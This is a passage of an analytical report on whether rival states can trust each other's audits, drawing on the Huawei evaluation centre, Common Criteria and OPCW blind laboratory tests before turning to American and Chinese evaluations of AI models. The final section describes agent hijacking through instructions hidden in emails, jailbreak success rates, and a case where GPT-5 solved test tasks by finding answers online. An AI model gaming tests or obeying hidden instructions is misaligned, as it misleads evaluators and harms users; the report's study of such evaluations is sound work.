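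Even a willing government would find it harder to open AI audit files than financial ones. In the company audits, China could separate most of what it considered secret from what inspectors needed to read. An AI auditor's file may describe how a model's safeguards fail or how its developer trained it, and the details inspectors need as evidence are also the ones that need to stay secret. Having inspectors read the files in a secure room and take nothing away would reduce the risk, but an expert can remember a good training method.

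## The Huawei evaluation centre: close technical testing that did not settle trust

Before American inspectors reviewed how Chinese auditors had checked a company's accounts, British inspectors had examined the Chinese company Huawei more closely, by reading the source code of its products. Huawei makes base stations, broadband units and other equipment for telephone networks. In November 2010 it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an arrangement with the British government to manage the risk of using its equipment in important networks.

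### A laboratory that belonged to the company it tested

Huawei owned the centre and paid for it, but the British government controlled who worked there. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, led the appointment of senior managers. Engineers needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and recruits worked under escort until they got it, which usually took six months. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) mentions three recruits who failed the vetting and had to leave.

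The oversight board began work in 2014 and reported every year to the National Security Adviser. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, chaired the board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. GCHQ could settle any disagreement, but the members agreed unanimously on every report from 2018 to 2021. Because Huawei's own representative accepted findings that embarrassed the company, those findings are hard to dismiss as British propaganda.

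Ernst & Young, paid by the British government, checked each year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre, and found only small lapses. In 2019, for example, Huawei was late with 5 of 30 hardware requests and received three reports on minor faults before the NCSC or the network operators did. GCHQ reviewed the centre's technical work.

The centre's work was never third-party testing under the ISO/IEC definition, because the centre belonged to Huawei, the maker, and took direction from the user's government. Its independence also depended on a letter from Huawei that delegated powers to the centre's director. Huawei was late in renewing the letter, which lapsed in December 2020, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021). That year a contractual problem limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined.

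To address the fear of theft, British officials judged the building secure enough for the work, and Huawei's headquarters accredited it to hold all of the company's source code. Knowledge of the faults was more sensitive, because an intelligence agency could use a flaw in Huawei equipment to spy on other countries. The centre normally told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. It could delay telling Huawei about a flaw of national significance while Britain protected its own networks, and it did so in 2019. A foreign government with the same equipment might reasonably have wondered whether GCHQ also used the delay to exploit the flaw.

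### Matching the inspected code to the running software

Programmers write source code as text, and a program called a compiler turns it into a binary, the ones and zeros that a base station runs. Inspectors prefer to read source code because it is much easier to understand. But if Huawei had built the network's binary from source code slightly different from what the inspectors saw, with a few extra lines that let an outsider in, the inspection would have missed those lines.

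The solution is a reproducible build. *in-toto at the Reproducible Builds Summit-Paris 2018* (Pühringer, 2019) quotes the usual definition, under which anyone with the same source code, tools and instructions can produce "bit-by-bit identical copies" of the finished software. An inspector compiles the source code she has read and calculates a hash of the result, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit changes. If this hash matches that of the binary in the network, the network is running the code she read, provided that the compiler adds nothing.

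Software that nobody has tampered with often fails this test, because a compiler may record the date or work differently on another machine. The British therefore asked for binary equivalence, which allows differences that are easy to explain.

The centre first tried to show binary equivalence in 2011 but failed. Huawei's delivery team in China had been sending only part of the source code, covering the features that British operators had bought, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it by the end of 2017. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced, so the inspectors had spent years examining incomplete code.

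The HCSEC Oversight Board's 2017 report, *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre*, concluded that the centre had helped ensure that risks were "sufficiently mitigated". A year later the board offered only limited assurance, partly because nobody could trace the running software back to the inspected code.

| Year examined | Product evaluations | Builds matched to their source code | Board's conclusion |
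|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | 1, not yet in any network | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | Still 1, which no operator could install; checks on 3 more unfinished | Limited assurance; no material progress |
| 2019 | 42 | 8 | Limited assurance; limited progress |
| 2020 | 24 | 8 | Progress on known faults; no overall improvement in quality |

When the centre looked into why the builds did not match, it found that build machines contained leftovers from earlier work. Some tools were so old that they could produce different output from the same input, and components with identical version numbers differed significantly. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) records that the NCSC had little confidence that Huawei itself knew what any given build contained.

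Even the eight matches in 2019 came from a special project for Britain, so the NCSC doubted that Huawei would keep producing them. Britain's four mobile operators were also running five versions of Huawei's 5G base station software. The NCSC had no evidence that Huawei sold the same versions elsewhere, so it could not rely on tests in other countries, and those countries would have had the same trouble relying on British tests.

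### What the inspectors found

In 2018 the centre compared two versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base station. The later one should have shown the benefit of several years of reform. The number of full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had fallen from 70 to six, but the later version still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006.

Huawei's rules also told programmers to avoid certain functions for copying data, because these can write past the end of the memory set aside for the data. On one circuit board that handled traffic from outside, about 11% of the direct calls to one family of copying functions were to unsafe versions. Some programmers had also redefined the name of a safe function so that it ran the unsafe one. A manager searching the source code for forbidden names would have missed this. It was symbolic compliance,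 which an inspector could detect only by reading the definitions or examining the binary.

The centre reported several hundred faults and other issues to operators in 2018 and significantly more in 2019, when it found critical flaws in broadband equipment. Huawei patched these on time, but its patch included a command that could switch off other defences. The company had promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, which the board described in 2019 as a budget "for as yet unspecified activities". By the end of 2020 Huawei had fixed the vulnerabilities the centre had reported that year, but the centre kept finding new problems of the same sort.

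The NCSC believed that the defects came from poor engineering rather than Chinese state interference, and thought that many kinds of attacker could exploit them. This judgement covers only the defects that the centre found. A deliberate weakness can look exactly like a programmer's mistake, and would be easy to hide among several hundred real mistakes.

Huawei (2019) announced that the board's report had confirmed its equipment had no "backdoors", or secret ways in. The board had not confirmed this, and could hardly have done so while most of the running software had not been matched to the inspected code. The law firm Skadden read the report in almost the opposite way, writing in *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) that it bolstered American concerns about the company.

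### Why Britain removed Huawei anyway

In January 2020 the British government decided to keep Huawei in its 5G networks under restrictions. NCSC (2020) advised operators to exclude the company from the core, which manages connections and subscribers' data, and to limit it to 35% of the outer network, which includes the equipment at phone masts. Less than six months later the government decided to remove Huawei from 5G altogether.

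The United States had tightened its sanctions in between. It had put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, which restricted the company's access to American technology. The NCSC thought these restrictions were manageable because Huawei had stockpiled parts and could design its own chips. On 15 May 2020 Washington extended them to chips that other companies made to Huawei's designs with American tools, and advanced chips were hard to make without such tools.

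Huawei could redesign its products around other companies' chips, or it could try to recreate the chip industry's tools without American technology, which the NCSC called a "truly Herculean task". With the second option, the centre would have had to examine products developed in a hurry with tools it had never seen. The NCSC doubted that the centre could gain confidence in those products, however many people it hired.

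The American sanctions also directly threatened the centre's ability to inspect Huawei's products for Britain. The centre was part of Huawei's British subsidiary, which was itself on the Entity List, so the new rules appeared to bar Huawei from sending it affected products and binaries. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a separate firm that was not on the list.

On 14 July 2020, the UK government told operators to stop buying new Huawei 5G equipment after December 2020 and to remove what they had by the end of 2027 (*Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*). Johnston (2020) reported in *UK 5G network faces three-year delay and £2bn extra cost* that the decision would delay the 5G network by up to three years. The government later made the removal deadline legally binding in notices to 35 operators (*Huawei legal notices issued*, 2022).

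Two accounts differ on how much the sanctions mattered. *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, from the defence think tank RUSI, argues that the new advice reflected Huawei's ability to function as a supplier rather than a new view of China's intentions. Meyer (2020), in *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei's 5G equipment*, saw the government as giving in to the United States and many members of its own party.

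Both accounts are probably partly right. The technical advice explains the ban on new purchases better than the removal of existing equipment, because the NCSC was still willing to oversee the Huawei 5G equipment already in the network. But a government that expected sabotage soon would hardly have allowed seven years for the removal.

### Safe as tested, and safe later

The centre could help establish whether a product was safe as tested, but not what the Chinese government might later make Huawei do. The NCSC treated Huawei as a high-risk supplier partly for reasons that did not depend on the company's source code. It cited a 2017 Chinese intelligence law under which Huawei could be ordered to act against Britain, and it expected the Chinese state to keep attacking British computer systems.

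Network equipment needs updates, and each update is a chance to add something harmful. A simple formula shows how this limits the value of an initial test:

confidence after n years = confidence after the test × (1 − yearly chance of a harmful change)ⁿ

Suppose, for illustration, that the test is perfect and that there is a 3% chance each year of a harmful change on government orders. Over the seven years that Britain allowed for removal, confidence falls to 0.97⁷, or about 81%. Improving the original test cannot raise this figure, but inspecting the updates can. If inspectors caught four out of five harmful changes before operators installed them, the yearly chance would fall to 0.6% and confidence after seven years would be about 96%.

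Supporters of the centre can reasonably argue that it was testing the right thing, because sabotage ordered by Beijing would usually have to be written into code, where an inspector with a reproducible build might find it. But the NCSC aimed to evaluate each relevant product at least every two years, so many updates could arrive between inspections. China could also use its leverage without touching the code, for instance by ordering Huawei to withhold repairs and spare parts in a crisis.

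Britain's main protection against such orders was to keep Huawei out of the core of its networks and cap the company's share elsewhere, which limited the harm Huawei could do even if the inspectors had missed something. The NCSC thought the risk would be unmanageable without these limits, so it never expected testing to settle the matter. By the NCSC's standard, the centre was a success. The board called the discovery of so many faults a sign of "the model working properly", and operators could act on faults they might otherwise have learned about from an attacker.

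Huawei got less out of the arrangement. It opened its code, paid for the inspections and put its name to damaging findings, but still lost its place in British 5G. The immediate cause was the American government's leverage over Huawei's suppliers, which no inspection in Banbury could have affected. Another company invited to show its secrets to a rival bloc would be right to ask whether a good result would protect its sales.

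An AI developer that keeps its model on its own servers has even more leverage than a maker of base stations, because it can cut off a foreign customer overnight. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model is better protected, since the developer cannot alter or withdraw that copy, and a certificate could name its exact weights. The copy might have contained a hidden fault from the start, so the first kind of testing would still be necessary.

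### Common Criteria and the limits of mutual recognition

Few products are examined as closely as Huawei's were in Banbury. Many governments rely on the Common Criteria, an international standard, for evaluating the security of firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. The maker writes a security target, a document that states what the product protects and against which threats. It hires an approved laboratory to check those claims, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. About thirty countries recognise one another's certificates.

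The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels, which state how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product.

| Level | Official description | What the evaluation involves, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Functionally tested | Tests of whether the product behaves as its documents describe |
| 2 | Structurally tested | A look at the basic design, the maker's own tests and likely weaknesses |
| 3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller testing, and checks on how the maker controls development |
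| 4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | The detailed design and samples of the source code |
| 5 and 6 | Semiformally designed or verified, and tested | A more rigorous description of the design and a harder search for weaknesses |
| 7 | Formally verified design and tested | Mathematical proof about the design |

The laboratory checks only what the maker claims, so a product with a high level can still be vulnerable to some attacks. Microsoft's Windows 2000 reached level 4 in 2002, against requirements that assumed well-managed users with no hostile intent. It needed security patches for years afterwards, but this did not contradict its certificate.

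Members originally accepted one another's certificates up to level 4. Since September 2014 they have automatically accepted them only up to level 2, unless the laboratory used a collaborative protection profile, a set of requirements and tests that members have agreed on for one type of product. Level 4 evaluations were slow and expensive, and they left so much to the laboratory's judgement that two products certified at the same level could have been tested quite differently. American officials in particular wanted narrower tests that any competent laboratory could repeat. A smaller group of European countries continued to recognise higher levels among themselves because they knew and trusted each other's certifiers.

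China is not a member of the arrangement, although it has adopted the standard for domestic use. A Chinese company can still hire a laboratory in a member country, and Huawei has obtained many certificates this way, including in Spain. Members therefore accept Chinese products that one of their own certifiers has approved, but they do not automatically accept a Chinese certifier's approval. The ship certifiers' association went further by including a Chinese member. Its members had less to fear from one another's governments, because a state gains little by hiding rust in a tanker but could gain a lot by hiding a flaw in a rival's firewall.

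China would have its own reasons to doubt the members' certificates. The National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, runs the American scheme, and Spain's certification body belongs to the country's intelligence service. Even a member may refuse to recognise another member's certificate if the product is to protect classified information.

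## Chemical weapons laboratories: blind tests shared among rivals

China is outside the Common Criteria arrangement, but it has laboratories in the same network as the United States, Russia and Iran. The network serves the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty that has banned chemical weapons since 1997. Most of the laboratories belong to armed forces or defence ministries, so they are not neutral. The OPCW still relies on them because it tests their skill and hides from them which samples are real.

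### Earning and losing a place on the list

In March 2026 the network had 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries, according to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026). The United States, Russia and China had two each. Any member state's laboratory can apply, as the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* explains. It needs accreditation, usually to the general standard for testing laboratories, and at least two As and a B in three consecutive proficiency tests, in which it analyses samples of unknown content. Once designated, it normally has to retake the test every year.

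For the test that began in October 2025, a South Korean laboratory hid seven chemicals in the samples and a Spanish one marked the answers (OPCW, 2026). One was thiodiglycol, which mustard gas leaves behind when it breaks down. Participants have 15 days from opening the samples to report their results, a scientist says in *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*, from Dstl, the British defence laboratory at Porton Down.

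A laboratory gets credit for a chemical only if it names it and supplies data that prove the identification. Identifying all seven chemicals earns an A, and identifying six earns a B. The Hungarian entrant named all seven but got a D because its data were insufficient every time. Reporting a chemical that isn't there earns an F. The penalty is severe because a false positive in a real case could lead to a country being wrongly accused of a grave crime. The OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis* calls such errors one of the biggest challenges in this work.

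Twelve of the 25 regular participants got an A, including both Russian laboratories, both Chinese ones, the Iranian one and the only American entrant. A year earlier, Britain's Porton Down laboratory had prepared a harder test, with eight chemicals, and a Brazilian laboratory had marked it (OPCW, 2025). Both Russian laboratories and the one Chinese participant found all eight. The German, Belgian and Spanish laboratories missed one chemical each, and the Japanese laboratory missed two. Russian laboratories did better on these British samples than laboratories from several of Britain's allies, so Russia would have trouble arguing that the West rigs the test.

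If a designated laboratory falls below the standard, the OPCW suspends it or withdraws its status, and it can no longer receive real samples. Four laboratories were under suspension in March 2026, presumably those in India, Japan, Poland and Romania whose recent grades were too low. Any participant that makes a mistake must explain the cause and the remedy before it can enter the next test.

But a laboratory could earn an A every year and still lie about a real sample on its government's orders. The OPCW's handling of real samples makes such a lie harder.

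### Three vials that look the same

The treaty's rules, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, let inspectors choose what to examine at a site, so their hosts cannot steer them to a clean tank. The hosts usually draw the sample while the inspectors watch. The inspectors then divide it into eight portions. They test two on site, keep five for laboratories abroad and give one to the inspected state, which can have it analysed if it suspects the inspectors of inventing or planting a result.

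The OPCW's *Off-Site Sample-Handling Exercise* (2003) describes a rehearsal of the remaining steps with a sample from Singapore. The team leader put the vials in a sealed container that would show whether anyone had opened it in transit. At the OPCW's own laboratory, near The Hague, staff checked the seals and weighed the samples to make sure nobody had swapped or removed anything. Cameras watched the building, and nobody could enter the sample store alone, which made tampering by a single insider difficult.

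Meanwhile, the chemists there had prepared two decoys for each outside laboratory: a control sample, to which they had added a known chemical, and a blank, which contained none. Laboratories in Britain, South Africa and the United States each received both decoys and a portion of the real sample in vials they could not tell apart.

A laboratory with poor equipment will miss the chemical in the control, and one with dirty glassware or chemists who expect to find poison will report something in the blank. A laboratory ordered to hide a nerve agent will find chemicals in two of the vials. If it can't tell which is the real sample, it has an even chance of reporting the control as clean and being caught. Falsely reporting a nerve agent is just as risky, because a clean sample looks the same as the blank.

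In the rehearsal, all three laboratories identified the control and reported nothing in the blank. They agreed on the main chemical in the real sample, but one found another chemical after concentrating its portion, so even honest laboratories can report different results.

In a real case, the treaty requires at least two designated laboratories to analyze the samples. The OPCW's Director-General selects the laboratories, so the inspected state can't choose a lenient one. The Director-General also keeps their names secret, so a government doesn't know whom to bribe or threaten.

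Proficiency tests used to be easier than real cases because the labels showed which vial was the blank, according to *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, which describes a trial at Lawrence Livermore, an American laboratory. A laboratory could do well on the test without showing how it would treat an unmarked sample. The OPCW's report on the 2003 rehearsal recommended unlabelled vials. Atas (2026), who heads Türkiye's designated laboratory, says that test sets now include a sample, a blank and a control.

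### When two laboratories agree

Suppose each laboratory has a 10% chance of reporting a wrong result, and one laboratory's errors have nothing to do with the other's:

chance that both are wrong = 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

The two laboratories are both right 81% of the time. They agree on the same wrong result at most 1% of the time, since two mistaken laboratories may name different chemicals. Matching results are therefore correct in about 99% of cases. However, the two will disagree at least 18% of the time, and the OPCW may then need its spare portions for a third opinion.

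The 1% depends entirely on independence. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a flaw in a shared method misleads both laboratories in the same way, and other, unrelated errors bring each laboratory's total back to 10%:

chance that both are wrong = 0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05 / 0.95)² ≈ 5.3%

Each laboratory is as accurate as before, but a shared mistake is now five times as likely. The designated laboratories do share some resources, including an OPCW database of more than 5,000 compounds, which may not contain the chemical in question.

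Governments can also break the independence by ordering two laboratories to report the same falsehood. If the four suspended laboratories are the ones with the low grades, 12 of the 25 active laboratories are in NATO countries and 4 are Russian or Chinese. With a random draw of two, the chances would be:

both from NATO countries = 12/25 × 11/24 = 22%

both Russian or Chinese = 4/25 × 3/24 = 2%

The Director-General can avoid such pairs because he doesn't draw at random, but his choice is secret, so a suspicious government cannot check that he has avoided them.

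Extra laboratories also don't help if someone contaminated the sample before the inspectors divided it, because they will all correctly identify a chemical that was not originally there.

### The Salisbury control sample

On 4 March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union, and blamed Russia, which denied involvement. At Britain's request the OPCW sent a team, which collected its own samples and had four designated laboratories analyse them. The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) confirmed the British identification of the chemical but did not say who had made or used it.

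Two days after the summary appeared, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Moscow had confidential information from the Swiss laboratory in Spiez. He claimed that the Salisbury samples contained BZ, an incapacitating agent, and one of the chemicals used to make it. He said that BZ had been in American and British arsenals, but that Russia and the Soviet Union had never developed it (Los Angeles Times, 2018).

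The Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, replied on 18 April in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018). He said the OPCW's own chemists had put the BZ ingredient, known as 3Q, in the control sample. Two laboratories had correctly reported it, and it had "nothing to do with the samples collected" in Salisbury. The laboratories had found no chemical besides the nerve agent in those samples.

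Spiez couldn't defend itself. Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018) quotes its spokesman as saying that its contract with the OPCW prevented it from confirming or denying anything. The OPCW also withholds the laboratories' full reports from member states to protect the laboratories' identity. The Moscow Times' *Russia Dismisses Chemical Watchdog's Spy Poisoning Probe as 'Strange'* (2018) reports that Russia remained sceptical.

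The OPCW's answer is much more plausible. Control samples had been part of its procedure for at least fifteen years, and a control containing 3Q explains why that chemical appeared in a laboratory report. Lavrov presented what appears to have been a correct quality check as evidence of a cover-up. But a government that distrusted the OPCW still had to trust its account of what the control contained, because the OPCW disclosed this only after the dispute had begun. It could have avoided this problem by giving member states a sealed description of the control before sending out the vials, which they could open once the results were in.

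The blinding was probably also weaker than in the rehearsal. A chemist who found a nerve agent in one vial and 3Q in another could have guessed from news reports which had come from Salisbury. A control containing a similar nerve agent would have disguised the real sample better.

The secrecy that hampered Spiez had a good reason. According to the UK government's *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons 89th session*, Russian military intelligence targeted the OPCW's offices in a cyber operation around the time of the Salisbury analysis, and the agents planned to travel on to a designated laboratory in Switzerland. Britain was a party to the dispute, but the Dutch security services disrupted the operation.

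That summer the same poison killed Dawn Sturgess and injured Charles Rowley in nearby Amesbury. Designated laboratories matched it to the Salisbury chemical and found one sample to be 97–98% pure (OPCW, 2018). This second set of samples supported the first finding, but Russia still denied responsibility.

### Syria and Russia's place in the OPCW

An accused state may not accept a finding even if it is technically sound. The OPCW's scientific advisers overlooked this when they wrote that the laboratories' results would ["always be convincing"](OPCW).

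After a chemical attack in Syria in August 2013, two designated laboratories found sarin in the tissue of a woman who had died, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Fact Sheet Chemical Warfare Agents* (2026). Russia, an ally of the Syrian government, accepted that someone had used poison gas but blamed the rebels. A laboratory can show that a sample contains sarin, but it usually can't show who released it.

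The attack on Douma in April 2018 was harder to investigate. Inspectors first reached one of the sites two weeks later, amid doubts about whether enough evidence remained (IDSA's *CBW News*, 2018). They collected environmental samples there with Syrian officials present, but gathered or received others in a neighbouring country (OPCW, 2018). Seals and escorts could not protect any of these samples before the inspectors had them.

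The laboratories found no nerve agent. In 2019 the OPCW found reasonable grounds to believe that the attackers had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, and in 2023 it blamed the Syrian air force. Russia rejected both conclusions. Much of the argument was about how two gas cylinders had reached the buildings, a question that no blind chemical test could settle.

In June 2018, member states gave the OPCW the power to identify those responsible for attacks in Syria, over Russian opposition. This made its reports more useful to victims but gave an accused government more reason to attack the organisation. After President Assad fell in 2024, Syria's new government committed to destroying what remained of his chemical weapons programme, as the British official Lillie noted in *Statement to the 109th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. That makes Assad's earlier assurances look less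 credible, though it doesn't prove who carried out any particular attack.

Russia is still a member of the OPCW but has lost influence there. In November 2026 it failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council, which oversees the organisation's work. It got 46 votes, while Poland got 117 and Estonia 111 (Pressorg24, *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО*). Its ambassador complained that countries with shared military and political interests now held over a third of the seats (Теляшев, 2026, *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом*). The next day his deputy accused several states of falsifying facts against Russia (Life.ru, 2026, *Россия обвинила ряд стран в фальсификации фактов в ОЗХО*).

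Both Russian laboratories were still on the list in March 2026, with straight As, because designation depends on test results rather than on votes, as Council seats do. Russia's state-owned ship classification society had no such protection when the other societies voted it out.

### What would work without a treaty

Unlike voluntary certification, the OPCW's system rests on a treaty that obliges member states to admit inspectors and gives those inspectors diplomatic protection. A state can reject an individual inspector in advance, but it cannot remove one from a team after receiving notice of an inspection. The inspected state also has no say in which laboratories analyse the samples. An AI developer in a voluntary scheme could refuse a visit, or leave if it disliked the results.

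The laboratory methods can be used without a treaty. Proficiency tests follow an ordinary international standard, and a contract could provide for seals, split samples, decoys and a second laboratory. A United Nations investigation made the 2013 sarin finding before Syria had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the designated laboratories have already worked outside the treaty. UNODA's *Procedures for sample collection, handling, storage, transport, and analysis* sets out the UN's own rules for tracking samples. The 2013 investigators still needed Syria's permission to enter.

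Even with a treaty in place, a country may not let a rival's laboratory analyze its samples. The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 on the condition that no sample taken on American soil leave the country for analysis. The United States has two designated laboratories, just enough to meet the treaty's minimum without foreign help. If both reported that an American factory was clean, they might well be right, but Russia would have little reason to treat them as independent of each other.

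## American and Chinese tests of each other's models

Testers can examine a Chinese open-weight model without asking China for a sample, whereas American chemical samples cannot leave the country for analysis. A tester downloads the model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training, and runs the model on its own computers. The developer never learns what the tester asked and cannot switch models during the test. The tester can also study the model's inner workings or retrain a copy to see how it changes.

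A closed model stays on its developer's servers. An outsider can buy access and see what goes in and what comes out, but the developer can watch the queries, filter the answers, update the model between tests or close the account. Since the leading American models are mostly closed and not on sale in China, a Chinese laboratory needs an account or a partner abroad to test them. American testers can therefore examine Chinese models much more closely than Chinese testers can examine American ones.

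### What the American centre found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the US Commerce Department's measurement institute. In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights, not through the company's own service.

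One test measured agent hijacking, which CAISI describes as an attacker hiding instructions in material that an AI agent will read. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise her inbox, and one of the emails might tell the agent to send her password to a stranger. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, followed such instructions 12 times as often as agents built on American frontier models. In the simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away login details.

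CAISI also tried jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model gives help it would normally refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. A third test counted claims that CAISI classed as inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives, and the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many as the American models.

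CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In July 2026 it published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, on a model from the company formerly called Zhipu. Later that month it assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

| Published | Model | Ability | Safeguards and other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
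| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | Best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | Easily hijacked and jailbroken |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Best Chinese model at its release; behind the leading American models | Heavily censored in Chinese, much less in English |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the American frontier | Cheaper than a comparable American model on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
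| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025 | Resisted every public hijacking attack; answered more sensitive biology questions than American models |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated network attack on average; the best American models reached 28.5 | Did not refuse to develop attacks |

The eight-month figure comes from a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model gets an ability score and each task a difficulty score on the same scale:

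chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability)/400))

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 therefore has a success rate of 93% (odds of 10^(460/400), or about 14 to 1). A single score does not show how a model's results vary between tests. V4 Pro scored 199 points below Anthropic's Opus 4.6 overall but did better on all three mathematics tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind.

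The newest assessment, of GLM-5.3, appeared on 17 September 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks.

### Whether a rival can be a fair examiner

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, introduced the first DeepSeek evaluation by saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The centre's mandate isn't neutral either. It has been renamed, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties, which include assessing "adversary" systems, working with the intelligence agencies and helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. The centre is a second party with an interest in the result. Even without orders, it might favour American companies,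 as credit raters favour their home countries.

The software developer Eric Hartford called the DeepSeek report a political attack on open models. He also objected, correctly, that it contained no evidence of a backdoor or of stolen data. Hijacking and jailbreaking tests measure how weak a model's defences are, not whether someone has sabotaged it. But the centre had not accused DeepSeek of sabotage in its main findings, and a company choosing a model for its email agent would want to know about the hijacking.

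A more technical objection is that the centre compares unlike things. In the GLM-5.2 tests, the American models ran with their developers' filters, while GLM-5.2 had only the refusals it had learned in training. CAISI chose this setup because it matches what users get if they run GLM-5.2 themselves, and acknowledged that Z.ai's own service might give different results. The comparison is useful to those users, but it is a poor guide to which company trained its model more carefully.

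CAISI also does not publish its hijacking and safeguard tests or PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language. This keeps developers from training on the answers, but it also means Beijing cannot check the questions. The Kimi K3 results are even harder to check, because the two institutes did not name the American models they used for comparison. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives only those models' average score, 76.2%, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3.

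Other practices make the centre's results more credible. It fixed its list of benchmarks before testing V4 Pro, so it could not pick the ones on which the model did badly. It repeated some of DeepSeek's and Z.ai's own published tests to check that it was running their models properly. For the mathematics tests, it gave GLM-5.2 an instruction that Z.ai had supplied, without which the scores were 5–10% lower. A hostile tester could have left the instruction out without anyone noticing. CAISI also searched its test records for cheating. On one set of hacking tasks, it found three instances in which GPT-5 had solved a task by finding the answer online, and none for the DeepSeek models it checked.

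The likely direction of bias matters too. The first section's calculation concerned a certifier that might pass every model on its government's orders. A rival's tester is more likely to fail them all. Suppose that a reader in Brazil sees a 30% chance that CAISI would condemn any Chinese model regardless of the evidence. With the same illustrative figures as before, a safe model fails with probability 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.335, and an unsafe one with probability 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 = 0.93. So:

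confidence after a fail = (0.50 × 0.335) / (0.50 × 0.335 + 0.50 × 0.93) ≈ 26%

confidence after a pass = (0.50 × 0.665) / (0.50 × 0.665 + 0.50 × 0.07) ≈ 90%

A fail from a tester the reader trusted would have cut the reader's confidence to 5%. Suspicion that the tester was under orders to condemn the model makes a fail much weaker evidence. It doesn't weaken a pass, because a tester under those orders would never have issued one. CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack is therefore better evidence than the same statement from Z.ai would be.

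### Chinese tests of American models

In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab reported tests of models from both countries for seven dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception and self-replication. For each, the lab set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line beyond which a developer should stop developing or deploying the model.

No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for manipulation because they were good at changing people's minds, but none crossed it for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. The laboratory could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical weapons. A new edition in February 2026 used harder cyberattack scenarios and studied how agents can go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools.

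Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, opened a public risk monitoring platform in November 2025. It covered about 50 models from 15 developers in China, the United States and Europe, and assessed their risks in cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. Each model gets one score for dangerous ability and another for safe behaviour, which the platform combines into a risk index. A model that is highly capable in virology but refuses dangerous requests can therefore have a lower risk index than a less capable model that answers every request.

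Both projects put Chinese and American models on the same scale, and neither sets out mainly to show which country leads, so neither is a direct counterpart to CAISI's work. American readers might still distrust a laboratory funded by the Chinese state, and they would be right to ask how it chose its thresholds. But the laboratory put Chinese models in the yellow zone as well, which a tester trying to promote national prestige would have been tempted to avoid.

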